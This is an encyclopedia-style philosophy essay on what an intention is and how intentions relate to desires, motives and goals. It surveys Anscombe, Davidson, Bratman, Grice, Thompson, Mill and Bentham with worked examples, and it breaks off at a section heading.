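# What an Intention Is, and How It Relates to Motives and Goals

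## The word "intention" and the chain from motive to goal

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, either now or later. Someone who intends to visit a relative at the weekend has stopped asking herself whether to go and has started planning around the visit. Lawyers use the concept when they grade crimes, moral philosophers when they judge conduct, and psychologists when they try to predict behaviour. Most people who use the word also have a rough picture in which something moves a person, she settles on a course of action, and the action serves a goal. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how accurate that picture is, partly because English speakers use "intention" and related words in more than one way.

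### Three uses of one word

Discussions of intention usually start from three ways of talking about it, which the British philosopher Anscombe distinguished on the first page of *Intention* (1957). People express an intention to do something later, called a prospective intention, as when a man says he is going to paint the kitchen. They call an action intentional when somebody did it on purpose. They also ask with what intention somebody acted, meaning what he was trying to achieve. This aim is called his further intention.

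The same words can express a prospective intention or make a prediction, as in Anscombe's example, "I am going to fail this exam". Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes the two by how the speaker would support the sentence. A student who is predicting failure would offer evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course, while one who intends to fail would give a reason for finding failure attractive, such as wanting to annoy his parents.

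An account that fits one of the three uses may be false of another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a critic intends to write a review before she has opened the book. Her intention is what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls "pure", meaning that nobody has acted on it yet, so there is no action to call intentional. Conversely, a person can wave to a friend on purpose without having planned to. If she has an intention at all, it is an intention in action, one that guides what she is doing now. People also do things on purpose with no further aim. A man drumming his fingers may answer "no reason" when asked why, and Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, points out that Anscombe accepted such answers but argued that they could not be the usual case.

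A harder case is a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally although he does not intend to. By Anscombe's own test, however, the poisoning is not intentional if he did not care about the poison and was only doing his job. Whether people must intend everything they do intentionally is therefore disputed.

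Anscombe found it implausible that "intention" simply has several meanings, as "bank" does. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) explains why with the example of starting a car. I might intend to start it, and I might start it intentionally. The intention does not guarantee that the engine will run, but everyday psychology assumes that the intention and the intentional action have something in common. According to *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention* (Melamed, 2020), either separate concepts happen to share a word, or a single concept appears in three different kinds of statement and philosophers need to explain why. Most philosophers of intention have tried to give that explanation, but they disagree about whether it should begin from a state of mind or from action itself.

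A shared word is weak evidence of a shared concept, though. Knobe and Burra report that people judge whether somebody had an intention by what they think was in his mind, but that their judgement of whether he acted intentionally also depends, at least in part, on whether the behaviour was morally good or bad. If that is right, people do not apply "intention" and "intentionally" on exactly the same basis, and the unity of the three uses has to be argued for rather than assumed.

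### Three visits

One example is enough to distinguish the remaining terms. On Wednesday, Mara decides to take the train on Saturday to visit her brother, who is ill and lives alone. She is worried about him and wants him to have company. She knows the trip means missing choir rehearsal, and she regrets that.

| Term | Meaning | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | A desire for something, whether or not one can do anything about it | That her brother had never fallen ill |
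| Desire | A favourable attitude to something, which by itself settles nothing | To see her brother; also, to sing on Saturday |
| Decision | The act of making up one's mind | What she does on Wednesday |
| Intention | The state of being settled on doing something | What she has from Wednesday until the visit is over |
| Motive | What moves a person to act | Worry |
| Goal | The state of affairs or action that a person's conduct is directed at | That her brother has company |
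| End | A goal wanted for itself | That her brother has company |
| Means | A goal wanted for the sake of another | Taking the train |
| Side effect | A result that a person foresees but aims at neither as an end nor as a means | Missing rehearsal |

All three of Anscombe's uses apply to Mara's trip. On Thursday she has a prospective intention to visit her brother, on Saturday she boards the train intentionally, and she boards it with the further intention of keeping him company. All three involve the same visit, which is a better reason to expect a connection between them than the fact that they share a word. Acting intentionally does not always involve a decision, however. Mara locks her front door on purpose on her way to the station, without having deliberated about it.

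Distinguishing desire from intention takes more care, because both are favourable attitudes and both can lead to action. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people tell the two apart in others, not what the two states really are. One criterion was what the desire or intention is about. In about 400 sentences from a news database, the words after "intend", "plan" or "decide" concerned the person's own conduct 98 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent after "want", "wish" or "hope". In ordinary English, for example, Mara can want her brother to recover but cannot intend him to.

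Malle and Knobe also examined commitment, by which they mean treating a question as closed, so that one acts on the answer and does not deliberate again. They asked students to fill the gap in a sentence about a woman who "_____ to move to Europe". When she had already given notice, 84 percent chose "plan", "intend" or "decide" over a verb of desire or need. The share fell to 41 percent when the sentence said only that she would move next year, and to 15 percent when the move had been her childhood dream and would happen "some day". Such figures shift easily with the wording of a questionnaire item, but a drop this large suggests that English speakers do consider whether a person has settled the question when they choose among these verbs.

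Commitment also explains why an intention is more than the strongest desire. On Tuesday, Mara may already have wanted to see her brother more than she wanted to sing, but still not have decided what to do. She could also want to do both on Saturday afternoon without making a mistake, but it would be a mistake to intend both if she knew she couldn't do both.

Two more passengers are each on their way to visit a sick brother, and each is missing the same rehearsal. One of them, Nora, has a rich brother and hopes that he will leave her his money, so her motive is greed. Like Mara, she intends to visit her brother and keep him company, but for her, keeping him company is a means of earning his gratitude, and her goal is the inheritance. Malle and Knobe would advise caution about saying that she visits "with the intention of inheriting", natural as the phrase is. People intend only their own actions,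 or what those actions directly control, and Nora's brother decides who inherits his money. They give the example of a woman who buys a lottery ticket "with the intention of winning the jackpot", where the phrase names a goal and not an intention proper.

Owen, the third passenger, goes because he thinks a brother ought to. He has the same goal as Mara, and he would consider the day a failure if the sick man spent it alone. But if asked whether he wants to go, he may well say no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers commonly reply that someone like Owen lacks appetite for the trip but not volition. In a broader sense of "want", the basic sign of wanting something is trying to get it, and in that sense Owen wants to go as much as Mara does.

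An observer on the platform would see three people doing the same thing on purpose. Mara and Owen have the same goal but different motives, while Nora's goal and motive both differ from theirs. So we cannot infer why a person is making a visit from her intention to make it. Nor can we infer her motive from her goal, at least when "motive" means a feeling or a trait. "Motive" can also mean an aim, and someone who says that Nora's motive is "to get the money" is restating her goal.

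In *The Unity of Motive*, Güver (2024) proposes that motives are "focal" desires, and that desires are dispositions that show in goal-directed behaviour. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Glass, for example, tends to break when struck, and it has that tendency even while it sits unharmed on a shelf. On Güver's account, Nora likewise desires the money even while she is thinking about her crossword.

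Philosophers of mind use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which is different from being an intention. Mara's worry is about her brother, and her belief that the train leaves at nine is about the train, so both have intentionality although neither is an intention. Her intention to visit also has intentionality, since it is about a visit. But psychologists, including Malle and Knobe, use the same word for the quality of being done on purpose.

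### From motive to goal

In the everyday picture, a motive leads a person to form an intention, and the intention is directed at a goal. Mara's worry leads her to settle on the visit, and the visit is for the sake of her brother's company. In this motive-to-goal chain, the motive is the input to the intention and the goal is its output.

The way people talk reflects something like the first half of the chain. Malle and Knobe gave students a sentence in which Carl "_____ to make a large charity donation". 97 percent picked a verb of intention when the sentence first gave his reason (he wished to show his relatives that he was generous), so that the donation resulted from his thinking. Only 43 percent did when Carl still knew little about charities and had yet to do that thinking. Observers therefore tend to treat desires as inputs to a person's reasoning and intentions as outputs. Malle and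 Knobe claim only a tendency, and they note that philosophers have described cases that run the other way. For instance, once Mara has settled on going, her intention becomes an input when she works out which train to book.

The output in that experiment is the intention, but in the motive-to-goal chain it is the goal, and there "output" can mean either what the intention is directed at or what it produces. Suppose Mara's train breaks down halfway and she spends Saturday in a waiting room. Her intention was directed at a visit but produced a wasted day. The missed rehearsal is the opposite case, because her intention produced it without being directed at it. The goal can count as the output whether or not the plan succeeds only if "output" means what the intention is directed at.

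That reading has its own difficulty, because the goal seems to belong at the beginning of the chain as well as at the end. Mara wanted her brother to have company before she thought of the train, and she chose the train because it would get her to him. In the sequence that Malle and Knobe attribute to common sense, a person starts with a desire for some outcome, which is her goal, and a belief that a certain action will lead to it. She forms the intention only after checking whether she can perform the action and whether she wants something else more.

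### What is in dispute

Whether the chain is right depends partly on where goals belong in it and partly on whether motives are causes. Anscombe denied that they are.

Both the motive and the goal may be vague. On Wednesday Mara might have settled only on "doing something for him", with no idea what, or she might have acted out of a mood she could not name. It is not obvious how little a person can have in mind and still intend something.

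Mara still intends to make the visit while she is asleep on Thursday night, so an intention need not be consciously experienced at every moment. But having one might require her to think of the visit when she sets out, or to be able to report her plan if asked.

Intending to do something takes more than being disposed to do it. Mara's intention to take the train does resemble a disposition, since it persists while she sleeps, just as glass stays fragile when nothing strikes it, and she will board on Saturday if nothing prevents her. But she may also be disposed to snap at her brother when she is tired, without intending to.

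Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Philosophers test definitions against imagined cases, which can refute a definition but cannot show how common such cases are in real life. Court judgments show how judges apply the words, and surveys show how ordinary speakers do. Researchers study awareness through laboratory experiments that compare what people do with what they report, and through clinical cases in which the two differ. Follow-up studies compare what people said they would do with what they later did, so they come closest to testing the idea that an intention is a disposition to act. Writing a definition in logic or mathematics requires a theorist to state exactly what would count as intending something, although an exact definition can still describe something other than intention.

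## Philosophical argument about what kind of state an intention is

On Tuesday Mara had not decided whether to visit her brother. By Thursday she intends to go, though she has taken no step towards it. Philosophers have described this change in five main ways. Her desires and beliefs may have shifted, or she may have reached a verdict in favour of the visit. She may have adopted a plan, or come to believe that she will go. A few philosophers deny that she is in a new state of mind and think that she is already in the process of making the visit, although she is still at home. The answer matters for the motive-to-goal chain, which places an intention in the middle as something separate from the action.

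### Desires and beliefs

The simplest view is that an intention is nothing more than what a person wants and believes. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson (1963) argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that his action is of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. If we add that he flipped it "with the intention of turning on the light", we describe the same action more fully but, in Davidson's view, do not refer to any further state or event.

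Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains why with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut, but he also wants a bottle of cream soda and thinks Gus sells it. Either desire would give him a reason to go, but he goes only for the haircut. On Davidson's account, the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. If that is right, a philosopher can explain acting with an intention in terms of desires, beliefs and causes, without supposing that people perform mysterious acts of will.

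In *Intending* (1978), Davidson himself described a case that this theory could not handle. A man intends to build a squirrel house, but he has not deliberated about it and may never do anything towards building it. There is no action here for the words "with the intention of" to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of the man. Ordinary actions raise the same problem. When Davidson writes the first letter of the word "action", his attitude towards writing the rest of it hardly differs from the intention he had just before he started. If intending is a state before the action begins, it would be odd for that state to vanish once he is writing.

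A reductionist can accept that the man with no hammer is in some state but hold that it consists of desires and beliefs. Audi (1973) proposed that to intend an action is to believe that one will perform it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards it. Ridge (1998) and Sinhababu (2013) have since defended reductions to desire and beliefs about means. Part of the attraction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*, is that desires and beliefs might connect intending with acting intentionally, which some rival theories have trouble doing. But having both the desire and the belief is not enough, because, as Davis objected to Audi, the two might be unrelated. For example, Mara might want to see her brother, and believe that she will see him only because her mother always drags her there.

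Desires also leave open what to do. A man can want clean teeth, know that he has to see a dentist to get them, and stay at home for years. Appealing to a stronger desire does not obviously help because, as Bratman points out, people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options, and their preferences need not change when they do. A reductionist therefore has to say which desires and beliefs settle what a person will do.

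### A verdict in favour of the action

Davidson concluded that intending is a state, then asked which state it is. He argued that forming an intention is not like making oneself a promise, because a person who changes his mind does not normally owe himself an apology. He also argued that intending differs from wanting. He wrote that he wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more.

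Davidson's own answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of judgement. A person can consistently judge that eating a poisonous sweet is desirable in so far as it is sweet and undesirable in so far as it is poisonous. Davidson called these judgements prima facie, and he thought that ordinary desires correspond to them. Because such judgements can conflict, a person who acts has to go further and treat the action as simply desirable, which Davidson called an all-out judgement. On his theory, an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of one's own future action, given what one expects to happen.

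This theory fits the London example, since Davidson wanted to go but never judged, considering all his reasons, that he should. It also connects intending with acting, because Davidson thought a brief action could itself be an all-out judgement. The squirrel-house builder and a man eating a sweet would then both be making such judgements.

Bratman objected that people can choose when they know neither option is better. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. If an all-out judgement ranks one option above every alternative, the ass can never intend to eat either bale. If it ranks an option only as no worse than the others, the ass can judge both bales this way, and so could intend to eat both while knowing it can have only one. Chislenko (2016) replied that the ass should let itself drift, without intending anything, until it is slightly closer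 to one bale and that bale looks better. But small advantages do not settle every choice. Someone torn between two very different careers may remain torn after one employer raises its offer by a few pounds, and can still decide.

People also act against their better judgement, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but lights another cigarette on purpose. Davidson replied that the smoker has reached only the conditional conclusion that the considerations he has in mind favour quitting. He may still judge, without qualification, that smoking is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* reports that few philosophers have found this convincing. It seems the smoker could understand that quitting is better exactly when the balance of reasons favours it, accept that the balance does favour it, and still not intend to quit. Some defenders answer that there are several ways of regarding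 an action as "to be done", and that weak-willed people act against only one of them. They then have to explain why we should describe intention in terms of value at all.

### A plan

Bratman thought that Davidson had paid too little attention to what people do with an intention after forming it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he described intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend not to reconsider, and that they reason from when working out how to do what they intend. A person who can commit herself in this way can decide in advance for moments when she will have no time to think or will think badly. She can also carry out long projects and coordinate with other people. Davidson's followers might reply that an all-out judgement could serve some of these purposes too, as long as the person remembers it.

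Bratman argued that plans bring these benefits only if the planner respects certain demands:

- Consistency: a person's intentions should fit together into one plan, and it should be possible for her to carry out the whole of it if her beliefs are true.
- Means-end coherence: if she intends an end E, and believes that she can achieve E only by intending the means M, she should intend M.
- Stability: once she has formed an intention, she should not reconsider it without a good reason.

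The rule of consistency is what makes it a mistake for Mara to intend both the visit and the rehearsal. She would break the rule of coherence by intending to go by train, believing that she has to buy a ticket, and not intending to buy one. Desires are not subject to either rule, and for Bratman this is a main reason to think that intentions are a distinct kind of state. (People often intend an end before they have chosen any means, so the rule of coherence applies as the time for action approaches.)

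Philosophers have argued mostly about the authority of these rules. Bratman pointed out that if an intention gave its owner a reason to carry it out, people could create reasons by making mistakes. For example, a man might have slightly better reason to repair his old car than to buy a new one, but irrationally decide to buy. If the decision counted as a further reason for buying, it could make the purchase rational. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Such a reason would also be too weak to explain why means-end coherence is a strict demand, since other reasons could outweigh it.

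Bratman argued instead that people should follow the rules because doing so generally gets them more of what they rationally want. Critics replied that if the benefits of the general habit give the man a reason for this particular purchase, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, he has good reason to maintain a habit that sometimes makes him act irrationally.

In later work Bratman adopted Broome's (2004) idea that the rule of coherence forbids only a combination of attitudes. The man must not intend to buy the car, believe that he has to borrow money to do so, and fail to intend to borrow. He can comply equally well by arranging a loan or by dropping the purchase, so the rule gives him no reason to buy. Bratman also came to hold that consistency and coherence allow a person to govern herself, and that self-governance is worth having for its own sake. According to Millgram's review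 of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman regards such requirements as part of what it is to be a plan. Raz and Kolodny, among others, reject separate requirements of this kind as a myth. In their view, if the man's reasons favour repairing the car, he can be criticised only on the basis of those reasons. This dispute is about why incoherence is a fault, and people can agree that intentions guide later reasoning without settling it.

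### Acting intentionally without intending the act

Bratman argued that the Simple View, his name for the claim that a person intends to do whatever she does intentionally, conflicts with the rule of consistency.

His argument uses a video game in which a player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and the player doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and when he hits the target he does so intentionally. Next, the player takes on two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits only target 1. He still hits it intentionally. Finally, suppose he knows that the machines share a link, which shuts them both down if he is about to hit both targets. He can win a prize for hitting either one. He reckons that trying for both gives him a better chance of hitting one of them, even allowing for the risk of a shutdown, and he hits target 1. Bratman then reasons as follows:

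1. The player hits target 1 intentionally, since he was trying to hit it and succeeded through his own skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard, and in the same way, to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so in having these two intentions he was irrational.
5. But he was not irrational, because playing both games was a sensible way to pursue the prize.

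Bratman rejects the Simple View because it leads to a false conclusion. The player may intend only to try for each target. He hits target 1 intentionally while carrying out that intention, because he wanted to hit it, hit it in the way he was trying to, and relied on his skill. Similarly, a basketball player who intends to take a jump shot knows that she will have to stop on her left foot, and she may do that intentionally even if it isn't part of her plan.

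Defenders of the Simple View might object that all the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets, rather than target 1 in particular. Bratman concedes that this would be the right description if the player had fired a single shot in the general direction of both. In the linked games, though, the player watches target 1, adjusts his aim to it and stops when he sees that he has hit it. Defenders might also accept that the player has inconsistent intentions but deny that he is irrational, because the prize gives him a good reason to have both intentions. Bratman replies that the prize gives him a reason to try for both targets, which he can do without intending to hit both.

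McCann (1991) objected that this reply multiplies states that resemble intentions. Bratman has to say that the player shoots "with the intention of hitting target 1" but does not intend to hit it, which separates two uses of the word that a theory ought to connect. McCann's objection does not rule out treating the rule of consistency as a presumption that good reasons can outweigh, or saying that the player partly intends each hit, as people can partly believe things. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* holds that the Simple View is false, but that Bratman's argument fails to show it.

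### A belief about what one will do

If someone asked Mara about her weekend, she would say, "I'm going to visit my brother", which sounds like a statement of what she believes will happen. Grice (1971) noticed that it is strange to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". He imagined a man who baffles his listener by announcing that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adding that he may be in prison by then. Grice concluded that, in the strict sense, a person intends to do something only if she is sure that she will do it. Harman, Velleman and Setiya have also argued that intending involves believing.

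The theory offers an explanation of Bratman's rules. Beliefs ought to be consistent with one another, so if Mara's intentions include beliefs about what she will do, her intentions ought to be consistent too. Means-end coherence is harder to explain this way. If Mara believes that she will travel by train and that nobody travels without buying a ticket, she ought to conclude that she will buy one. But she could conclude this merely as a prediction about herself, and her beliefs would then be as they ought to be even though she had not formed an intention to buy a ticket.

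Some of these philosophers followed Anscombe, who held that a person acting intentionally knows what she is doing without observation. Someone pumping water can say that he is pumping water without inferring it from watching his arm. Anscombe accepted that his eyes can help him, but she thought his knowledge goes beyond anything he could learn by looking or work out from evidence. She also thought that such knowledge differs from ordinary belief in what counts as a mistake. Suppose Mara intends to get off at her brother's station but becomes absorbed in a book and stays on the train. An onlooker who predicted that she would get off made an error of judgement, but Mara's mistake is in what she did. This knowledge need not be a conscious thought, so Anscombe's view does not imply that people are always thinking about what they intend.

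Davidson rejected the belief condition. In his example, a man presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies, without knowing whether the tenth sheet is taking the ink. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, and he intends to make ten. Davidson thought that such doubts should not rule out an intention to act in the future either. In a familiar case, someone intends to post his bills on the way to work but does not believe he will, because he knows he is forgetful. In Bratman's version, an absent-minded cyclist plans to stop at a bookshop but knows he may well ride straight past.

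Davidson also had an explanation for the oddness Grice had noticed. A speaker who says "I intend to go" usually entitles others to expect him, so the belief that he will go may be implied by the announcement rather than by the intention. On this account, the concertgoer's statement was accurate but misleading. He could not have fixed this by listing every condition on which his attendance depended, because no such list would be complete.

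Harman and Velleman answered the doubtful cases by saying that the copier intends only to try. Yet if he tries and fails, it seems wrong to say that he has done everything he intended. The reply works even less well for the forgetful man, who may not believe that he will even try to post the bills. Setiya weakens the condition instead. On his view, forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be, and this can be true of the forgetful man. Weakening the condition to a belief that one will probably act may not be safe, because Bratman thinks that rational intentions should be able to combine into a rational plan. Suppose I think I have a 60 percent chance of posting the bills and, independently, a 60 percent chance of stopping at the bookshop. I should then give myself only a 36 percent chance of doing both, so I could intend to do each errand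 but not to do both.

Another question is what justifies a person's belief that she will do what she intends. Mara does not decide to visit her brother by collecting evidence that she will. Davidson considered this the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to shorten sail, but the squall is not in itself evidence that he will. Grice complained that a belief formed simply by deciding would be "licensed wishful thinking". He preferred to say that a person wills to act and then infers from her will and her abilities that she is going to act.

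Velleman and Harman replied that a person may form a belief before she has evidence for it if she knows that forming it will supply the evidence. Critics compare this to believing that one can leap over a chasm because the belief would make the leap succeed, which looks more like faith than ordinary planning. Setiya answers that people are exempt from the usual demand for evidence when they know how to perform the action.

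A theory of this kind must also say which beliefs about the future are intentions. Velleman suggested that people tend to do what they expect to do because they want to understand themselves. But a person may expect to trip on a step or mispronounce a word, and nobody thinks this gives her a motive to do either. Harman's later formulation avoids the problem by counting a belief as an intention only if it can guide and motivate action through practical thought. However, this definition depends largely on guidance, so a defender of plans can ask what the belief adds.

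### Being already under way

Anscombe thought the theories so far were mistaken to treat an intention as a state of mind that a person has in addition to whatever she is doing. The man who pumps the poisoned water can be described as moving his arm, working a pump, supplying a house or poisoning the people in it. Millgram compares these descriptions to nested dolls. If someone asks the man why he is moving his arm, he gives the next description out, that he is pumping. On this view, the intention is in the way the descriptions fit together, and when the man explains why he is doing something, he is describing more fully what he is doing.

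Anscombe argued that if an intention were an extra item added to a stretch of behaviour, it could be an intention to do something quite unrelated. A woman chopping vegetables could declare that she was enlisting in the army. Millgram does not think this argument works as it stands. Philosophers who regard an intention as a mental state think it directs behaviour rather than merely being added to it, and a state could hardly direct the chopping of vegetables without being closely fitted to it.

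Thompson (2008) developed Anscombe's idea into a theory of intentions for the future. He proposed that to intend something is to be in progress towards doing it intentionally, even if the progress is so slight that it would be odd to mention it. Someone can be doing something without ever finishing it, as when a man is crossing the road and a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. People also use the same verb form well in advance, as when someone says on Thursday, "I'm visiting my brother on Saturday."

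This would explain why people intend to do things, rather than simply intend that things be so, and why "I'm buying a ticket because I'm visiting my brother" and "I'm buying a ticket because I intend to visit my brother" are nearly interchangeable. But neither point rules out the view that an intention is a state of mind. If an intention is a state that guides what it represents, for instance, it has to represent something a person can do.

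Thompson's theory has an obvious difficulty with people who intend to do something but have not started. Someone buying flour and eggs is not yet baking, and someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has nothing to prepare. Thompson can answer that these actions are already in progress in a very weak sense, but the weaker the sense, the harder it is to say what would count against the theory.

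The theory has more trouble with a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has just taken a wrong turn without realising it. If he is no longer on the way to doing what he intends, he has an intention without being under way, and the theory is false. Thompson's defenders can say that he is still under way, since someone can be in the middle of doing something and fail to complete it. But then he is in progress towards something that has become impossible, and it is hard to explain what directs his steps towards it except the intention in his mind. Some philosophers respond by treating successful action as the basic case and mere intending as a defective form of it, much as others treat mere belief as a defective form of knowledge. They still need to explain how a state can be a form of action, which is something that happens.

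Intentions can also be negative or conditional. I may intend not to be hit by a car on my way home, or to have a drink or a dessert but not both, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. In each case it is hard to say what action I am already performing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention*, the theory is incomplete until its defenders can do so. Plans don't raise this problem, because a plan can include an "if" or a "not".

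### When an intention causes the movement in the wrong way

An intention can cause the intended movement without making it intentional. This is a problem for the obvious account of how intentions relate to actions if they are mental states, which is that they cause them. Suppose a man has agreed to signal to his confederate by shaking. His intention to shake makes him so nervous that he starts shaking before he does anything to carry it out. The intention has caused exactly the movement he intended, but he is not shaking intentionally.

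Davidson gave a similar example without an intention in it. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused him to let go, but he never chose to. Davidson thought it wouldn't help to add that the desire and belief made the climber want to loosen his hold, because that want could also loosen his grip by unnerving him. He wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

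Others have been more hopeful. Mele requires the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, so that nervousness cannot come between them. But ordinary actions also have intermediate causes, in the brain and often in further intentions, so he has to say which ones are harmless. Peacocke, Bishop and Smith look at how the movement would have varied in different circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would work his fingers differently if the rope were sticky, and would stop if he noticed that a safety catch still held the other man to him. The climber whose nervousness loosens his grip would do neither. Frankfurt and Setiya make the related point that in an intentional action, the person's attitude guides the movement for as long as it lasts, rather than merely setting it off.

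These repairs deal with movements of the body, but events can also depart from a plan after the body has moved. In another of Davidson's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired intentionally and got the death he wanted. A common answer is that he did not kill intentionally because the death did not happen the way he planned.

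Anscombe drew a more radical conclusion and denied that carrying out an intention is a matter of cause and effect at all. The case of the nervous confederate does not require this conclusion. A philosopher could still regard intentions as mental states and treat "carrying out an intention" as a basic notion, without defining it in terms of causes. But the case does show that the chain from motive to goal is incomplete if its links are only causes, because an intention may cause the very movement a person intended without the person making that movement on purpose.

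### How much the cases prove

An imagined case can refute a definition when people on all sides describe it the same way. Hardly anybody would say that the nervous man shook on purpose, so causation by a matching intention is not enough for intentional action, even if such cases are rare. The squirrel house example convinced Davidson to give up part of his own theory. It has less force against Thompson, who can say that the man who intends to build the house is already, very faintly, building it.

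The carbon copier is less decisive, because the parties disagree about what he intends. Someone who is sure that he intends to make ten copies will conclude that intending does not require belief, while someone who is sure that intending does require belief will conclude that he intends only to try. Bratman acknowledges the same problem with his absent-minded cyclist, so he does not base his case against the Simple View on the belief condition. He relies instead on the premises that the player hits target 1 intentionally, has the same attitude to both targets, and is not irrational. Critics can resist his conclusion by disputing his description of the hit or by relaxing the consistency rule, and Bratman admits that his case depends partly on how well his wider theory works.

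Philosophers also rely on their own sense of how to use the words. If ordinary speakers let their moral opinions affect whether they call an action intentional, as Knobe and Burra report, then a verdict about the man who pumps poisoned water may reflect disapproval of him as well as a view about his mind. Judgements about "intend" may be steadier, and the theories agree on several of them. A person can intend something before taking any obvious step towards it, and can want something very much without intending it. These two points rule out the idea that an intention is simply the strongest desire or a description of what someone is visibly doing, but they do not settle whether it is a plan, a belief or a carefully specified set of desires.

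## Philosophical argument about motives

In the motive-to-goal chain, a motive comes before the intention and leads a person to form it. Whether a motive belongs there depends partly on what "motive" means, because people use the word both for what someone feels and for what she is trying to get.

### A feeling or an aim

Güver compares two sentences. In the first, a woman killed her injured son and her motive was compassion. (She was the defendant in the English case of Inglis, where the court held that her motive did not affect her guilt.) In the second, someone entered a building and her motive was to steal. "Compassion" names a feeling that seems to have driven the mother to act, while "to steal" names an aim beyond entering the building.

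Legal theorists have built a general view on each use of "motive". On what Güver calls the Separation Thesis, motives are emotions or character traits that cause intentions. The motive explains why someone acted, and the intention identifies what she was doing. On the Connection Thesis, a motive is itself a kind of intention. The jurist Salmond (1913) distinguished a wrongdoer's immediate intent, which corresponds to the crime, from his ulterior intent, which is his purpose in committing it. Salmond thought "ulterior intent" was just the legal name for a motive. Ulterior intent corresponds to what philosophers call a further intention.

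Each view fits one of the sentences. The Separation Thesis explains compassion well, but stealing is not a feeling, and the theft has not yet happened when the intruder opens the door, so it cannot have caused her to open it. The Connection Thesis explains the theft well, but nobody intends compassion. We could say that the mother intended to end her son's suffering, but someone else could have the same aim without compassion, for instance because the noise kept her awake.

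The three train passengers' motives are just as hard to fit into one view. Mara's worry is a feeling, and Nora has both a trait (greed) and an aim (the inheritance). Owen goes because he thinks a brother ought to, which is neither a feeling nor a further result he hopes to achieve by going.

The ambiguity has also affected moral argument. In a footnote in *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied to J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman who thought that the rightness of saving a man from drowning depends very much on the motive. Davies imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who pulls the man out only to torture him. Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. An intention, he wrote, is what a person wills to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant wills something different from what an ordinary rescuer wills, because his rescue is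 the first step in a far worse act. Mill thought that if two people did exactly the same thing and differed only in their feelings, their acts would be morally alike, although we might think much better of one person than of the other.

Mill therefore kept "motive" for feelings and counted the tyrant's further aim as part of his intention. A follower of Salmond would say that the tyrant's motive was to torture his enemy, which describes the same facts in different words. But Mill's definitions don't make clear how to classify Nora's inheritance. If the inheritance is part of what she wills to do, she and Mara are doing different things from the moment they board the train. If it is not, because Nora can only hope that her brother will leave her the money, then it fits neither of Mill's categories, since it is not a feeling either.

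### How a future result can move someone now

Mara's brother will not have company until Saturday, so his having company cannot have caused her to decide on Wednesday. Yet it seems natural to say that it moved her. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham explained how both can be true. He imagined that a fire breaks out next door and you run out of your house. He called the fire, your belief that it may spread, and your uneasiness at that thought motives "in esse", meaning that they already exist. Being burnt is only a motive "in prospect", and it stops being a motive if it happens.

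According to Bentham, your present uneasiness is closest to the act, but the pain you expect is the original link, because you would not be uneasy without it. He thought people call both of them motives because they are hard to tell apart and people seldom need to do so. The distinction solves one puzzle about the chain, which was that the goal seemed to belong at both the beginning and the end. The brother's company comes at the end, but Mara already has the thought of it on Wednesday, and that thought can influence her decision.

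Elsewhere in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham wrote that "the causes of intention are called motives". This sounds like the Separation Thesis, but he also used these causes to define what a person intends. He called a result directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. His example was Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot King William II while they were hunting. If Tyrrel hated the king and wanted only the pleasure of destroying him, the death was "ultimately" intentional, because the prospect of it was enough to move him. If he wanted to rob the body, the death was only "mediately" intentional, because it would not have moved him without the prospect of plunder.

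Bentham called motives such as avarice and benevolence fictitious entities. He thought the real motive was always some pleasure or pain that a person expected, and that the familiar names mixed a description of it with praise or blame. People call a man's motive industry when he ploughs a field for money and lucre when he murders somebody's enemy for money, although the same interest in money moves him in both cases. On this view, anyone who says that Nora goes because of greed is saying that she wants money and that she should be ashamed of it.

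The claim that every motive comes down to pleasure or pain is harder to accept. Owen does not look forward to his visit. Bentham could say that Owen goes to avoid shame, since Bentham counted the fear of shame among the motives connected with reputation. But Owen might go even if nobody would ever know whether he had. Bentham could then say that Owen goes to avoid an uneasy conscience, but without independent evidence of one, his only reason for saying so would be that his theory requires it.

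### Whether motives are causes

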